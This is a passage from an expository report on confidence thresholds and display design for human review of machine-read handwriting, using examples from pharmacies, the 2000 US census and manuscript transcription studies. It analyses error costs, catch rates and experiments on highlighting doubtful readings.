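Suppose a check costs 0.10, in any currency, and the checker finds nine out of ten wrong readings. A misread remark on a prescription, such as "collect after 4 pm", costs 2 on average, mostly for a phone call. The threshold for remarks is then 1 − 0.10/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.944. Checking a remark that scores 0.97 prevents an expected harm of 0.054, about half the cost of the check. At a score of 0.90, the check prevents an expected harm of 0.18, which is more than it costs.

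If a wrong dose costs 500, the threshold is 1 − 0.10/(500 × 0.9), or about 0.9998. A check is then worth making if more than one dose in 4,500 is wrong. By the 3/n bound, the pharmacy would need about 13,500 checked doses with no errors to show that its high-scoring readings are wrong no more often than that. Few pharmacies will ever have such a test set, so in practice following the rule means checking every dose.

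### What the rule assumes

The rule needs calibrated scores. For a field where an error has a harm of 5, it accepts readings that score above about 0.978. The overconfident pharmacy reader described earlier gave 700 fields an average score of 0.98, so the rule would accept a typical one. But only 95 percent of those readings were right, so checking one prevents an expected harm of 0.225, more than twice the cost of the check. The pharmacy should use the measured 0.95 as p instead of the displayed score.

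It also needs harm expressed in money. For a misread remark, staff time is a fair estimate. The 500 for a misread dose is an average over many errors that a pharmacist would notice and a few that could kill someone, and sensible people could disagree about it by a factor of ten. At a land registry, a title searcher or a buyer usually pays for a wrong lot number, perhaps decades later, so a registry that counts only its own costs will set the threshold too low.

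Finally, the rule treats each field separately, but errors can cluster. If a checker finds that the machine has read one of a nurse's 1s as a 7, her other numbers need checking too, even though their scores haven't changed. Ten wrong entries on one patient's chart may also do more than ten times the harm of one.

The formula leaves out the errors that checkers introduce. Suppose a checker turns one correct dose in 1,000 into a wrong one. The benefit of a check is then (1 − p) × h × c − p × h × 0.001, and the threshold for doses drops from 0.9998 to about 0.9987. Above that, the check costs more than it saves. But a pharmacy can hardly distinguish a true probability of 0.9987 from one of 0.998, so having a second person confirm any change to a high-scoring dose would be better than leaving those doses unchecked.

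### The cost of accepting more readings

To see what a threshold does, an organisation can plot the share of fields it accepts without a person against the error rate among those fields. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. The pharmacy's 1,000 checked fields give four:

| Lowest score accepted | Share of fields accepted | Errors among them | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70% | 35 | 5.0% |
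| 0.90 | 85% | 59 | 6.9% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 94 | 9.9% |
| None | 100% | 124 | 12.4% |

The curve depends only on how well the scores rank the readings, so recalibrating them all with the same increasing function doesn't change it. For doses, the part that matters most is the left end, where only the highest-scoring readings are accepted. Here, even among the 70 percent of readings with the highest scores, 5 percent are wrong, so none of these thresholds makes it safe to accept a dose without a person checking it.

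Serrano, Civera and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Balancing Error and User Effort in Interactive Handwriting Recognition*, plotted similar data for RODRIGO, a Spanish manuscript of 853 pages from 1545. They sorted the machine's words from least to most confident and kept a running count of the errors. Most errors were among the low-scoring words. However, more than 40 percent of all words had a confidence score of exactly one, and no threshold can separate words with the same score. Even with the threshold that best divided right words from wrong ones, almost a quarter of the errors were above it. Their system is more than a decade old, so the numbers won't match a current one, but a hospital can draw the same plot from any set of checked readings.

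### Why doses and remarks need different thresholds

With a single threshold for all fields, the checker spends much of their time on errors that hardly matter. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 remarks and 1,000 doses, and enough staff for 300 checks. Each group has the same scores and accuracy as the pharmacy's fields. A threshold of 0.90 sends 150 remarks and 150 doses to the checker, who catches about 58 errors in each group.

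If the hospital instead accepts all remarks unchecked and checks every dose that scores below 0.95, it still makes 300 checks. The checker catches about 80 wrong doses and no wrong remarks. At the costs given above, catching the extra wrong doses saves about 10,800, while missing the wrong remarks costs about 117.

When staff are limited, the hospital should rank fields by the harm a check is expected to prevent, not by score alone. A dose with a calibrated score of 0.99 has an expected harm of 0.01 × 500, or 5, while a remark with a score of 0.50 has an expected harm of 1. Staff should check the dose first, even though its score is much higher.

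This doesn't conflict with Gurram's finding that separate thresholds can reduce the share of fields accepted. He held all groups of fields to the same error limit, whereas here the limits differ because errors in some fields do more harm than errors in others.

General advice to hospitals often leaves open which confidence scores should trigger a review. A trade article, *Reliable AI Document Processing Needs Operational Proof* (2026), recommends a confidence score for every extracted field and automatic review of any field that scores below a set threshold. It also recommends recording each score and whether a person reviewed the field, which would give a hospital some of the data it needs to set thresholds. But it doesn't explain how to set them, and it reports no results from a hospital that has done so.

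### Accept, mark or check everything?

An organisation can accept high-scoring readings unseen, show the checker everything with the doubtful readings marked, or have a person carefully check every field. In the invented batch from the beginning, 100 of the 1,000 fields are marked. Under the first option, the checker catches 27 of the 30 errors in the marked fields. Under the second, the checker also sees the unmarked fields and catches 5 of their 20 errors at a glance.

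Suppose a careful check costs 0.10 and catches 90 percent of errors, a glance costs 0.02, and the checker introduces no new errors. The last three columns show the cost of checking plus the harm from the remaining errors.

| Policy | Errors left | Cost of checking | Total if an error costs 2 | Total if it costs 5 | Total if it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unmarked fields unseen | 23 | 10 | 56 | 125 | 11,510 |
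| Show everything, with marks | 18 | 28 | 64 | 118 | 9,028 |
| Check every field carefully | 5 | 100 | 110 | 125 | 2,600 |

Accepting unmarked fields without looking at them is cheapest for remarks, and full checking is cheapest for doses by a wide margin. Showing everything with marks is cheapest only if an error costs between about 3.60 and 5.50. That range depends heavily on how many unmarked errors people catch at a glance. If they skim past unmarked text and catch none, the glances cost 18 with no benefit.

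A person making 1,000 careful checks would probably catch fewer than 90 percent of the errors, given the miss rates of 16 to 30 percent that Garza and colleagues cite for human inspection. Even if the checker caught only 70 percent, full checking would leave 15 errors and cost 7,600 in total for doses, still less than either alternative.

If a policy accepts some fields unseen, the organisation won't learn about errors in them unless someone checks a random sample. A hospital could use different policies for different fields on the same form, such as accepting high-confidence readings of remarks unseen but requiring a person to check every dose.

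### How the 2000 US census divided the work

The US Census Bureau used the first of these policies in the 2000 census. According to its report *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004), the system processed about 152 million forms and was the bureau's first use of high-speed optical character recognition on handwritten answers. When the software's confidence in a reading was high, the system accepted it, and keyers saw the answer again only for quality control. Otherwise, an operator typed the field from a "snippet," an image of part of the form.

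The operator typed the whole field, not just its doubtful characters. Lockheed Martin, the contractor that built the system, had concluded from a dress rehearsal that this gave the most cost-effective combination of accuracy and speed. Other methods might have been faster but less accurate.

In *Evaluation of the Quality of the Data Capture System*, Conklin (2003) examined a sample of 768,000 short forms and 768,000 long ones. Clerks retyped the answers after the census, and analysts judged what each respondent had meant. The bureau's report also gives figures from a research group at the Rochester Institute of Technology, which sampled the production data.

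| Measure | Rochester sample | Conklin's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten fields accepted without keying | 81.2% in the first pass, 64.8% in the second | 78.9% |
| Errors among accepted fields | 0.4% | 1.0 to 1.1% (median) |
| Errors among keyed fields | Less than 2.2% | 4.8 to 5.3% (median) |
| Errors among all handwritten fields | 0.7% | Not given |

The two sets of error rates aren't directly comparable because they use different data and definitions. Conklin calls his rates upper limits for errors caused by the technology, partly because he collected the data before the census had finished all its quality checks. But his test for handwritten fields counted a reading as wrong only if its characters differed from the intended ones by more than a set amount, so a field with a wrong character could still pass. This leniency may be reasonable for a surname in a census, but it would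 make the test useless for a dose. His median for keyed fields also includes some tick boxes.

The system met its accuracy targets of 98 percent for letters and 98.5 percent for digits among accepted readings, and 96.5 percent for fields typed from images. GAO's *2000 Census* (2000), a letter from the audit agency of the US Congress, also reports that the system exceeded its key goals in the first pass, including the one for character recognition.

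In Conklin's sample, people still had to type about 6.7 million of 31.5 million handwritten fields. The bureau had overestimated how fast people could type and didn't have enough of them to finish everything on time, so it had to split the work into two passes, with the most important fields first. The first pass captured the answers it needed to apportion seats in Congress, and the second captured the answers to the social and economic questions on the long form.

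More than half of the remaining errors were probably in the fields that people had typed. If Conklin's medians were averages, every 100 handwritten fields would contain about 0.8 errors from accepted readings and 1.1 from typed ones, although people typed only 21 of the 100 fields. The typists received the messiest answers, so these figures don't show that the software read better than they did. A catch rate measured on ordinary handwriting is probably too high for the low-scoring fields a threshold sends to people, so an organisation should measure c on those fields.

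Operators sometimes typed exactly what the software had read, which Conklin calls redundant keying. The bureau notes that readings with low confidence were often correct. But in all the redundant cases Conklin analysed, the reading shared by the software and the operator didn't match what the analysts thought the respondent had meant. Names were the worst category, especially the middle initials of people listed late on a household's form. Conklin doubted that redundant keying was worth eliminating for a one-character field.

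The typists' instructions also caused errors. Typists were supposed to fill a field with nines if the value exceeded a limit, and with eights if they couldn't determine the number. One division of the bureau found an error rate of nearly 45 percent in income fields filled with nines. Sending a field to a person can therefore make the reading less accurate if the rules are confusing, which is another reason to measure how often checkers spoil correct readings.

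For one question, on race, the bureau sent the answer to an operator whenever the software detected several marks, regardless of the confidence score. Race was a sensitive subject, and respondents could tick more than one box. Lockheed Martin reported that this rule increased accuracy significantly, though the bureau's report gives no figure. Conklin suggested testing whether the software could process these answers without the errors that typing introduces. A pharmacy that checks every dose makes the same kind of exception for an important field.

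The census accuracy rates are impressive for 2000, but they wouldn't justify accepting doses without a person checking them. In the invented pharmacy, a check is worthwhile if more than 0.02 percent of doses are wrong. The error rates among accepted census fields were roughly 20 to 50 times that threshold.

### Letting the user choose the error rate

A transcriber may prefer to choose an acceptable error rate rather than decide how much to check. *The GIDOC Prototype*, by Serrano, Tarazón and colleagues, describes software for old manuscripts that lets the user set the highest error rate to tolerate in the unchecked text. The software estimates the error rate in that text and adjusts the amount of checking to match.

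In the 2014 version of the method, the software reads a block of several thousand lines and estimates how many errors it contains. It can't simply add up one minus the score for every word, because so many wrong words have scores near one. Instead, it sorts earlier, checked words into groups by score and measures the share of wrong words in each group, much like histogram binning. The estimate for the unchecked words is

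estimated word error rate = α × Σ P(wrong) / N

where P(wrong) is the measured share for a word's group, α is the average number of corrections per wrong word, and N is the estimated number of words in the true text. With 32 groups, the estimate closely followed the real distribution of errors. The user checks the least confident words in the block until the estimate for the rest drops below the limit. The software then retrains its reader on the checked words and on the unchecked ones with high scores.

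Serrano and colleagues tested this on RODRIGO and another Spanish manuscript, with limits of 9, 18, 27 and 36 percent. A program simulated the human user and supplied the correct text for every word the software selected for checking. For RODRIGO with a limit of 9 percent, the simulated user had to check 51.1 percent of the words, and the final text had a word error rate of about 9 percent. An older method, which estimated errors line by line, overestimated them. It required checking 67 percent of the words and left an error rate of 7 percent. When 22.5 percent of the words were checked, the new method left an error rate of 20 percent, compared with 27 percent for the old one.

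Both methods did better than having the user transcribe the first part of the manuscript and leaving the rest to the machine. Part of that gain comes from retraining on better-chosen words, so it doesn't measure the contribution of the confidence scores alone. The simulated user never missed an error or introduced one, and the experiment didn't measure working time. A real person checking half of a sixteenth-century manuscript would probably leave more than 9 percent of the words wrong.

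An error rate of 9 percent means about one wrong word in every line of these manuscripts. That may be good enough to search a chronicle or follow its meaning, but not to index a register of deeds. The method also treats all words alike, so a wrong lot number counts no more than a wrong "the". A registry could keep the method of estimating errors but multiply each word's probability of being wrong by the harm that error would do.

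The researchers also tried fixing the amount of checking instead of the error rate, dividing it equally among the blocks. The final accuracy was about the same for a given amount of work, but the equal division sent the user more words that were already right, because the reader had improved by the later blocks and needed less checking.

The error estimates had a similar problem. They became too pessimistic towards the end because they relied on checked words from all the earlier blocks, including those processed before the reader improved. Serrano and colleagues suggest using only the most recent blocks. A hospital that kept its old thresholds after updating its reader would likewise waste checks if the reader had improved, and would accept too many errors if it had become worse.

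## How should a doubtful reading be displayed?

The designer has to decide what the checker sees when the software flags a reading. Suppose the pharmacy's reader outputs "0.5 mg", with a score of 0.62 for the decimal point and at least 0.98 for every other character. With a threshold of 0.90, only the decimal point is in doubt. The designer could show this doubt in several ways, alone or combined.

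| Display | What is on the screen | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Character mark | "0.5 mg" with the point in yellow | Look at the ink between the 0 and the 5 |
| Field mark | The whole dose in yellow | Compare the whole dose with the ink |
| Graded shading | Each character in one of several colours | Decide which colours need a closer look |
| Number | "0.5 mg (62%)" | Decide whether 62 percent is good enough |
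| Alternatives | A list with "0.5", "05" and "6.5" | Choose one or type something else |
| Gap | An empty box | Type the dose from the image |
| Image beside the text | The ink directly above "0.5 mg" | Compare the two, whatever the score |

### Marking a character, a word or a field

A mark on the decimal point directs the checker to the right spot, and the check takes a second or two. But a checker who looks only at the point may not notice that the 5 is really a 6. A mark on the whole dose takes longer to check but covers both errors. It also works when the machine drops the point and outputs "05", if the score for the whole reading is low.

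IBM's Datacap, a program for processing forms, marks both doubtful fields and the doubtful characters in them. According to IBM's *Confidence levels*, it gives each character a confidence level from 1 to 10 and shows a field in yellow if any character is below 10. The web version shows the doubtful characters in red. The desktop version highlights them on a cut-out of the scanned image, which seems better for a reading like "0.5" because the checker needs to look at the ink anyway.

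By default, even a confidence level of 9 counts as doubtful. In IBM's example, a pick-up date turns yellow because two of its characters have levels of 7 and 4, although the next seven all have 10. A hospital with messy charts could find most of its fields yellow. The hospital can set a different limit for individual fields, for example keeping the strict default for doses and relaxing it for remarks.

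LEADTOOLS, a toolkit that developers build into their own programs, can colour a doubtful character or put a symbol such as an asterisk in front of it. The example in its documentation, "ta*king", is harmless in a sentence. But in a dose such as "0*.5 mg", the checker could misread the asterisk, which will also end up in the record if the program doesn't remove it before saving the text.

Dictionaries can also change which words a program marks as doubtful. LEADTOOLS can treat a word as certain even if all its characters are doubtful, usually because the word is in a dictionary. This prevents some false alarms, but it could also leave "prednisone" unmarked when the doctor wrote "primidone". WordScan, an older program for printed text, had the opposite fault. According to Caere's manual, it marked words missing from its dictionary even when it had read every character correctly. In a pharmacy,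 every new brand name would cause a false alarm until someone added it to the dictionary. Neither approach helps distinguish "0.5" from "05", because a dictionary of words can't show which number was written.

### Shades, numbers and colours

If readings are either marked or unmarked, the designer decides what counts as doubtful. Graded shading gives the checker more information but leaves some of that decision to them. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that colours each token a language model generates by its probability. Dark green means at least 0.8, light green, yellow and orange cover successive steps of 0.2 below that, and red means anything below 0.2.

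The tool is for auditing language models, and its color scale would be dangerous for prescriptions. It would show the decimal point scored at 0.62 in light green, which stands for "high" confidence. It would show characters scored at 0.81 and 0.999 in the same dark green, although the difference matters a great deal for a dose. A scale for doses would need most of its steps between 0.9 and 1.

Graded colours can change which items people correct, at least with pictures. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct boxes that software had drawn around objects in images for training self-driving cars. One group saw plain boxes, and the other saw boxes with borders ranging from blue for low uncertainty about the box's position to red for high uncertainty. People who saw plain boxes tended to adjust those that were already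 good and leave the uncertain ones alone, while people who saw the colours tended to adjust the uncertain boxes and leave the good ones alone.

The gains from colours were small. The researchers measured accuracy as the area shared by the corrected box and the true box, divided by the total area the two covered. Average accuracy rose from 88.28 to 88.98 percent with colours, and the time per image fell by 7.2 percent, from 26.69 to 24.76 seconds. The time saving was not significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.086). The gain in accuracy was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the software's boxes, although it remained significant on the harder images. No group saw a simple two-level mark, so the experiment didn't test whether shading is better than a plain highlight. The task also differs from checking a handwritten record, because a slightly misplaced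 box is still mostly right, unlike a dose with a missing decimal point.

A number such as "62%" looks precise but is useful only if the scores are calibrated. In Martuscelli and colleagues' factory test, anyone who took the displayed scores literally would have expected more than half of the correct readings to be wrong. Dozens of percentages on one form also take time to read.

Some tools for correcting automatic speech transcripts show a category first and the exact score only on request. In YuJa's *Getting Started with Captioning Confidence Scores*, the user chooses a threshold of 50, 75, 80 or 90 percent. Words below it appear in blue, and hovering over any word shows its score. This display would suit a pharmacy, but the pharmacy should set the threshold, not the individual checkers. Otherwise, two checkers may see different marks on the same dose, and a busy checker can hide most of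 the marks by lowering the threshold.

Echo360, another speech tool, underlines words that score below a value set on a slider. The slider starts at the transcript's average score, which would be a poor threshold for medical or legal records because it would underline some readings even on an excellent page and leave many unmarked on a terrible one.

Red-green colour blindness is fairly common among men, and many who have it find a scale from green to red hard to use. Some people also see red as very dark, so IBM's red characters could look much like black ones to them. Telestream's *Transcription Review and Editing* describes speech transcripts with doubtful words in yellow, red or orange, which can also be hard to tell apart. Blue and red are usually safer. An underline or a symbol works without colour and remains visible on a black-and-white printout. A decimal point is only a few pixels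 wide, and a highlight of the same width is easy to miss. A thick outline around the whole dose would be easier to notice and would not depend on colour.

### Offering alternative readings

The software can also list the next most probable readings, so that the checker can correct an error with one click. In Telestream's editor, the user confirms the word, picks an alternative or types the right word. A list is especially useful when the software drops a character. If the screen shows "05" with "0.5" below it, the checker knows to look for a decimal point, whereas a highlight on "05" would show only that the reading is doubtful.

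A checker given a list of possible readings may choose the one that makes the most sense without looking at the ink. Each option is on the list because it resembles the handwriting or fits the context, so a wrong one can look convincing. Stedman (2009), in *Aiding Human Discovery of Out-of-the-Moment Handwriting Recognition Errors*, used such lists as the source of planted errors for monitoring checkers, reasoning that these would be about as noticeable as real misreadings. If 0.5 mg and 5 mg are both ordinary doses of a drug, the checker needs the image to choose between them. If only one is ordinary, the checker will probably pick it, even if the doctor deliberately wrote the other.

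A list of alternatives also lets checkers replace a correct reading with a wrong one in a single click, so they could introduce more errors into correct fields. The list may not include the right reading, as Sarawgi and colleagues found for nearly half of the errors they flagged. How often people accept an alternative without looking at the handwriting is an open question. A cautious designer would place the handwriting directly above the list, leave every option unselected, and require the checker to type a dose instead of clicking on it.

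*AI-Assist in FromThePage* (Bastida, 2024) explains why the developers of FromThePage, a website where volunteers transcribe archive documents, decided against showing alternative readings. They get a machine reading from Transkribus, then ask ChatGPT to correct its errors. ChatGPT's version reads well, but the developers found its corrections "plausible but wrong", because they didn't come from a better reading of the image. Volunteers therefore never see the corrections. Wherever the two versions differ, the software replaces the text with a puzzled-face emoji, and the volunteer has to consult the image to fill the gap.

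### Leaving a gap

If the software leaves a gap in place of a doubtful reading, the checker has to type the entry from the handwriting without seeing the software's guess. For "0.5 mg", the software should leave out the whole number, because showing "0_5" would lead the checker to expect exactly one character between the digits. The drawback is that the checker has to type the dose even when the software read it correctly, and gets no help from the software with difficult handwriting.

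University students who tested FromThePage's new feature liked having a machine-made draft to edit but were less happy with the emoji that replaced doubtful text. Bastida gives no figures comparing accuracy with and without the emoji, so they may still have helped. The developers were still testing whether an emoji should replace a single character or a whole word.

Gaps help only where the software detects a possible error. ChatGPT works from the text alone, so it may miss an error in "05". The developers also report that it leaves personal names unchanged. If "Harmen" is misread as "Harmon", the volunteer will probably see the wrong name and no emoji.

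A gap left by the software also has to look different from a field that is empty on the page. If a blank allergy box can mean either that the nurse wrote nothing or that the software withheld its reading, the checker may skip a box that has writing in it. A label in the gap, such as "type from image", would prevent this.

### Keeping the handwriting in view

Marking a doubtful reading helps only if the checker then looks at the handwriting, so the position of the image matters as much as the mark. The Transkribus editor shows the scan beside the text, and clicking on a line of text highlights it in the scan. In eScriptorium, another platform for transcribing manuscripts, clicking on a line opens a window with the image of that line and a box for typing. eScriptorium's guide to manual transcription describes no marks for doubtful readings. When comparing versions of a line, the platform shows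 deleted characters in red and added ones in green, so adding red confidence marks would give the colour two meanings.

FromThePage can also lay the machine's text over the page image, and users can zoom in on a word they can't read. The overlay makes it easy to match each word to its handwriting, but the overlaid text could cover a faint decimal point. For a dose, showing the handwriting above the machine's text is safer than laying the text over it.

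### Spellcheck and discarded pen strokes

In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Stedman tested several displays on handwritten forms. The work began with the case of nurses who record vital signs with a digital pen and check the machine's readings hours later, perhaps at the end of a 12-hour shift. Stedman designed seven aids for finding errors and tried early versions on two computer science graduate students and a nurse. The participants had filled in a short survey on a tablet several weeks earlier, and they thought aloud as they checked it.

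The spellchecker, which underlined misspelt words in red, caught none of the wrong readings, because Microsoft's handwriting reader matched its output to a dictionary so strictly that none of them contained a spelling error. Stedman had occasionally seen it produce a misspelling at other times, so a spellchecker might catch a rare error. Handwriting readers that favour likely words will cause the same difficulty today, since "prednisone" is correctly spelt even if the doctor wrote something else.

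Another aid was better suited to catching a missing decimal point. It highlighted in orange any pen strokes in the image that the machine reader had ignored as accidental. If the reader output "05" for a handwritten "0.5", the point would turn orange. The aid had to infer which strokes the reader had ignored, so it read each stroke alone and together with its neighbours, and highlighted the stroke if none of the results appeared in the reader's version of the word. One of the three people found a couple of errors this way, but there were so many false alarms that Stedman considered the aid no better than comparing the ink and the text without it.

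The method needs a record of the pen strokes, so it won't work on scanned forms. Software could still highlight any specks it removed while cleaning the image, so that the checker could see if a decimal point had been lost.

An animation that redrew the handwriting stroke by stroke helped none of the three people who tried it, because they waited for it to finish and then compared the results. All three noticed misread words immediately when a computer voice read the text aloud, so Stedman included speech in the main experiment, but it did badly there.

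### Stedman's comparison of four displays

Sixteen people from the university campus, aged 19 to 55, took part in a one-hour session on each of five days. On the first day, they used a digital pen to copy product names, codes and prices onto five paper order forms. On each of the next three days, they checked the previous day's forms with one of the displays and filled in five more. They checked the last set on the fifth day. Everyone used all four displays, in an order that Stedman varied systematically.

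Each form had 53 fields and a three-minute limit, with a countdown on the screen. Stedman prepared the text to be checked rather than using a machine reader's output, and planted the same 25 errors in each set of five forms for every participant. He or she chose these errors from mistakes that a real machine reader had made in earlier tests. If someone had copied an item wrongly by hand, Stedman changed the text on the screen to match, so that the slip wouldn't count as another error.

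The displays differed in how people compared the text with the handwriting:

- With paper beside the screen, people compared the typed fields with the form they had filled in.
- With the handwriting above the active field, the ink appeared only for the field the person had clicked on or reached with the tab key.
- With character types emphasised, a slider enlarged and coloured all the letters, all the numbers, or all the punctuation and symbols.
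- With speech output, a computer voice read each field aloud while the screen showed the handwriting.

The last column of the table shows the number of errors people missed plus the number of correct fields they changed, divided by the 265 fields in each set. This assumes that each planted error was in a different field.

| Display | Errors caught, out of 25 | Correct fields changed | Time for five forms | Fields still wrong |
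|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper beside the screen | 21.31 | 1.19 | 632.6 s | 1.8% |
| Handwriting above the active field | 22.75 | 1.31 | 649.1 s | 1.3% |
| Character types emphasised | 19.56 | 1.00 | 681.9 s | 2.4% |
| Speech output | 16.31 | 0.75 | 726.3 s | 3.6% |

Showing the handwriting above the active field raised the catch rate from 85 to 91 percent. People took 16.5 seconds longer over five forms, or about 11 seconds for each extra error caught. According to Stedman, every participant did at least as well with this display as with paper. The evidence is fairly weak, because the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was .047, just below the usual limit of .05. The p-value for the differences in time was just above that limit (.056), and the differences in the number of correct fields changed were not significant. Most of the wrong changes came from people misreading their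 own handwriting.

Speech was significantly worse than paper. Participants found the voice hard to understand, and one compared it to someone with a very heavy accent. A current synthetic voice might do better, particularly since reading aloud worked well for some students in Barchard and colleagues' later experiment. In principle, speech could help checkers notice a dropped decimal point, because "zero five" sounds different from "zero point five".

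Half of the participants preferred the display that emphasised character types, although it came third in both errors caught and speed. They said it reduced ambiguity and split the work into smaller tasks. Seven preferred the handwriting above the field, and one preferred speech. People may well like a display that makes the work feel easier, so a hospital shouldn't choose one by asking staff which they prefer. Preferences can also be almost evenly split. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), 18 people preferred moderate highlighting of speech transcripts and 16 preferred none.

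People caught fewer errors on average with the slider than on paper, even though setting it to emphasise nothing made the display identical to the typed form in the paper condition. Stedman suggests that the emphasis drew attention away from other errors. This is plausible, especially when "0.5" has become "05". Someone who emphasises punctuation to check decimal points would see nothing enlarged in "05" and might think it correct. But the difference from paper was not significant (p = .23), and some participants did much better with the emphasis than others did.

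Showing the handwriting above the field put the ink close to the text and also made people go through the form one field at a time, and either change could explain why it helped. Stedman proposed a further experiment to separate the two, in which all the ink stays visible, either on a separate copy of the form or directly above each field. The comparison with paper also provides little evidence about current editors that already show a scan beside the text.

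The participants were checking their own writing from the day before, which is easier than reading a stranger's prescription. About one field in 11 contained an error, and Stedman wasn't sure whether that rate was realistic. People might become careless if errors were more common, or trust the machine too much if they were rarer.

None of the four displays used the reader's confidence scores. Stedman left out confidence marks because research on speech transcripts had suggested that people miss more of the unmarked errors when there are such marks. The experiment therefore supports showing the handwriting next to the dose, but it didn't test whether to highlight the "0.5" in yellow as well.

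## Does marking doubtful readings reduce the errors that remain?

A mark can draw the checker's attention to one error and away from another. In the invented batch from the beginning, the checker caught 64 percent of the errors on a screen with marks. To judge whether the marks helped, we need to know what percentage the same checker would have caught without them. The marks helped if that figure is 50 percent, but did harm if it is 80 percent.

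Now let r be the share of the reader's errors that carry a mark, m the catch rate for marked errors, u the catch rate for unmarked ones, and b the catch rate for all errors on a screen without marks. Marks reduce the number of missed errors only if

r × m + (1 − r) × u > b

Suppose marks cover three quarters of the errors, the checker catches 91 percent of those, and the catch rate without marks is 85 percent. Then u must be above 0.67. The marks raise the catch rate by 6 points on three quarters of the errors, so they can afford to lower it by up to 18 points on the other quarter. If they cover only half of the errors, u must be above 0.79. Solving for r gives the coverage that marks need:

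r > (b − u) / (m − u)

The value of b has to come from the same screen. With Stedman's best display, which put the ink above the active field, people already caught 91 percent of errors, so marks added to it would have to beat that rate. The test also gives every error equal weight, so a pharmacy should apply it to doses separately. It doesn't count correct readings that checkers change to wrong ones, and false alarms could make such changes more common.

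### How many errors would marks on handwriting cover?

After the display experiment, Stedman ran Microsoft's handwriting reader on 40 of the completed forms, written by ten of the participants. The forms contained more than 2,100 words, numbers and codes. The reader assigned each a confidence level from a set of three. The last column below is the product of the first two.

| Confidence | Share of all words | Wrong at this level | Errors per 100 words read |
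|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50.5% | 6% | 3.0 |
| Intermediate | 3% | 31% | 0.9 |
| Poor | 46.5% | 41% | 19.1 |

The reader got about 23 percent of the words wrong. If the software marked only the words with poor confidence, the marks would cover 83 percent of the errors. But almost half of all words would be marked, and 59 percent of the marks would be false alarms.

Stedman used these figures to project how many errors would remain after checking. The projection assumes that checkers catch 91 percent of the marked errors, the rate for the display with ink above the field, and none of the unmarked ones. The projected error rate after checking is 5.8 percent with marks and 2 percent without them.

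The first figure includes 4 percent for errors in words read with strong confidence. This is too high, because 6 percent of 50.5 percent is 3.0 percent. The 4 percent is consistent with leaving words with intermediate confidence unmarked too. The corrected residual error rate is 5.7 percent if the software marks only words with poor confidence, and 4.8 percent if it also marks those with intermediate confidence. Without marks, the rate is 2.1 percent.

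Nobody in this analysis checked a form with marks on it, and the result depends largely on the assumptions. The analysis assumes that a checker catches 91% of the errors that marks cover, with or without the marks (m = b = 0.91), so marks can't help with those errors. It also assumes that the checker misses every unmarked error, which Stedman describes as a worst case. The benefit he had in mind was speed, because a checker who looks only at marked words has less than half of the text to check.

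Marking doubtful readings doesn't always catch most of a handwriting recognition system's errors. Sarawgi and colleagues' rule for Old Nepali manuscripts missed three quarters of the errors and raised many false alarms.

### Gains on marked errors and losses on unmarked ones

Experiments on speech recognition provide estimates of m and u. Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, asked 16 people to dictate news paragraphs of about 20 words each. The software then hid the original paragraph and displayed its transcript, in which 8.5 percent of the words were wrong. For half of the paragraphs, it underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger red for lower confidence scores. Participants clicked on each error they noticed, and the software corrected it, so the experiment measured how well people found errors rather than how well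 they typed.

The underlining was almost invisible for scores above 0.9, so the researchers treated errors with those scores as unmarked. They compared the catch rates for marked and unmarked errors with the rates for errors in the same score ranges on the plain screen.

| Errors | Caught on the plain screen | Caught with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.9 or below (marked) | 81% | 92% |
| Score above 0.9 (unmarked) | 82% | 71% |
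| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The gain on marked errors is well supported (p = .001). The loss on unmarked errors is just as large but less certain (p = .085), and the overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = .39). On the plain screen, people caught about the same share of low-scoring and high-scoring errors, so the marked errors weren't simply easier to see.

With these catch rates, marks must cover at least 48 percent of the errors for people to catch as many as they would without marks. The overall catch rate of 84 percent implies that the marks covered about 62 percent, so they helped slightly. Vertanen and Kristensson also report that 3.4 percent of words were errors without a visible underline and 7.7 percent were correct words with one. If both are shares of all words, about six in ten marks were false alarms. Marks can evidently direct people to errors even when most marks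 are false alarms, at least when only about one word in eight is marked.

The software could also mark missing words. At each point in the recording, it compared the probabilities of several words with the probability that the speaker had said nothing. If it left out a word but wasn't sure, it showed an underlined gap, which was wider when the omission was more likely to be a mistake. Handwriting software could show a similar gap for a decimal point if it output "05" but kept the probability of "0.5". The paper doesn't report how many missing words people found this way.

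The results apply only partly to handwriting. The participants relied on memory to check words they had spoken a few seconds earlier, whereas someone checking a prescription usually didn't write it but can see the original handwriting on the screen. This could make the loss on unmarked errors smaller, but only if the checker looks at the unmarked fields.

Earlier research on speech recognition provides less support for marks. Burke and colleagues (2006) had people correct voicemail transcripts with words shaded by confidence. Kuhn and colleagues, in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, cite the experiment as evidence that highlighting can slightly improve accuracy without changing speed. But Vertanen and Kristensson write that the experiment never varied the shading independently of other features. If they are right, any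 improvement in accuracy may have had another cause.

Vertanen and Kristensson also discuss an experiment by Suhm and colleagues (2001), in which marks made no difference to how fast people corrected their text. The recogniser got 25 percent of the words wrong. Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that marks become less useful as errors increase, because users ignore the marks and check everything when so much of the text is marked. The same could happen with the handwriting reader that Stedman tested, which had an error rate of 23 percent.

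### When marks cover only about half of the errors

Kuhn and colleagues compared marks with actual errors for nine speech recognisers, including Amazon's, Google's and OpenAI's Whisper, on 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, 41 to 55 percent of marks fell on real errors (precision), and 36 to 64 percent of errors carried a mark (recall). Recall is the r in the break-even test, so some of these recognisers would fall short of the 48 percent needed in the dictation experiment.

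Even these figures are optimistic. The researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after comparing it with the correct text, which a real user doesn't have. They also left out 7,489 missing words because those had no confidence score.

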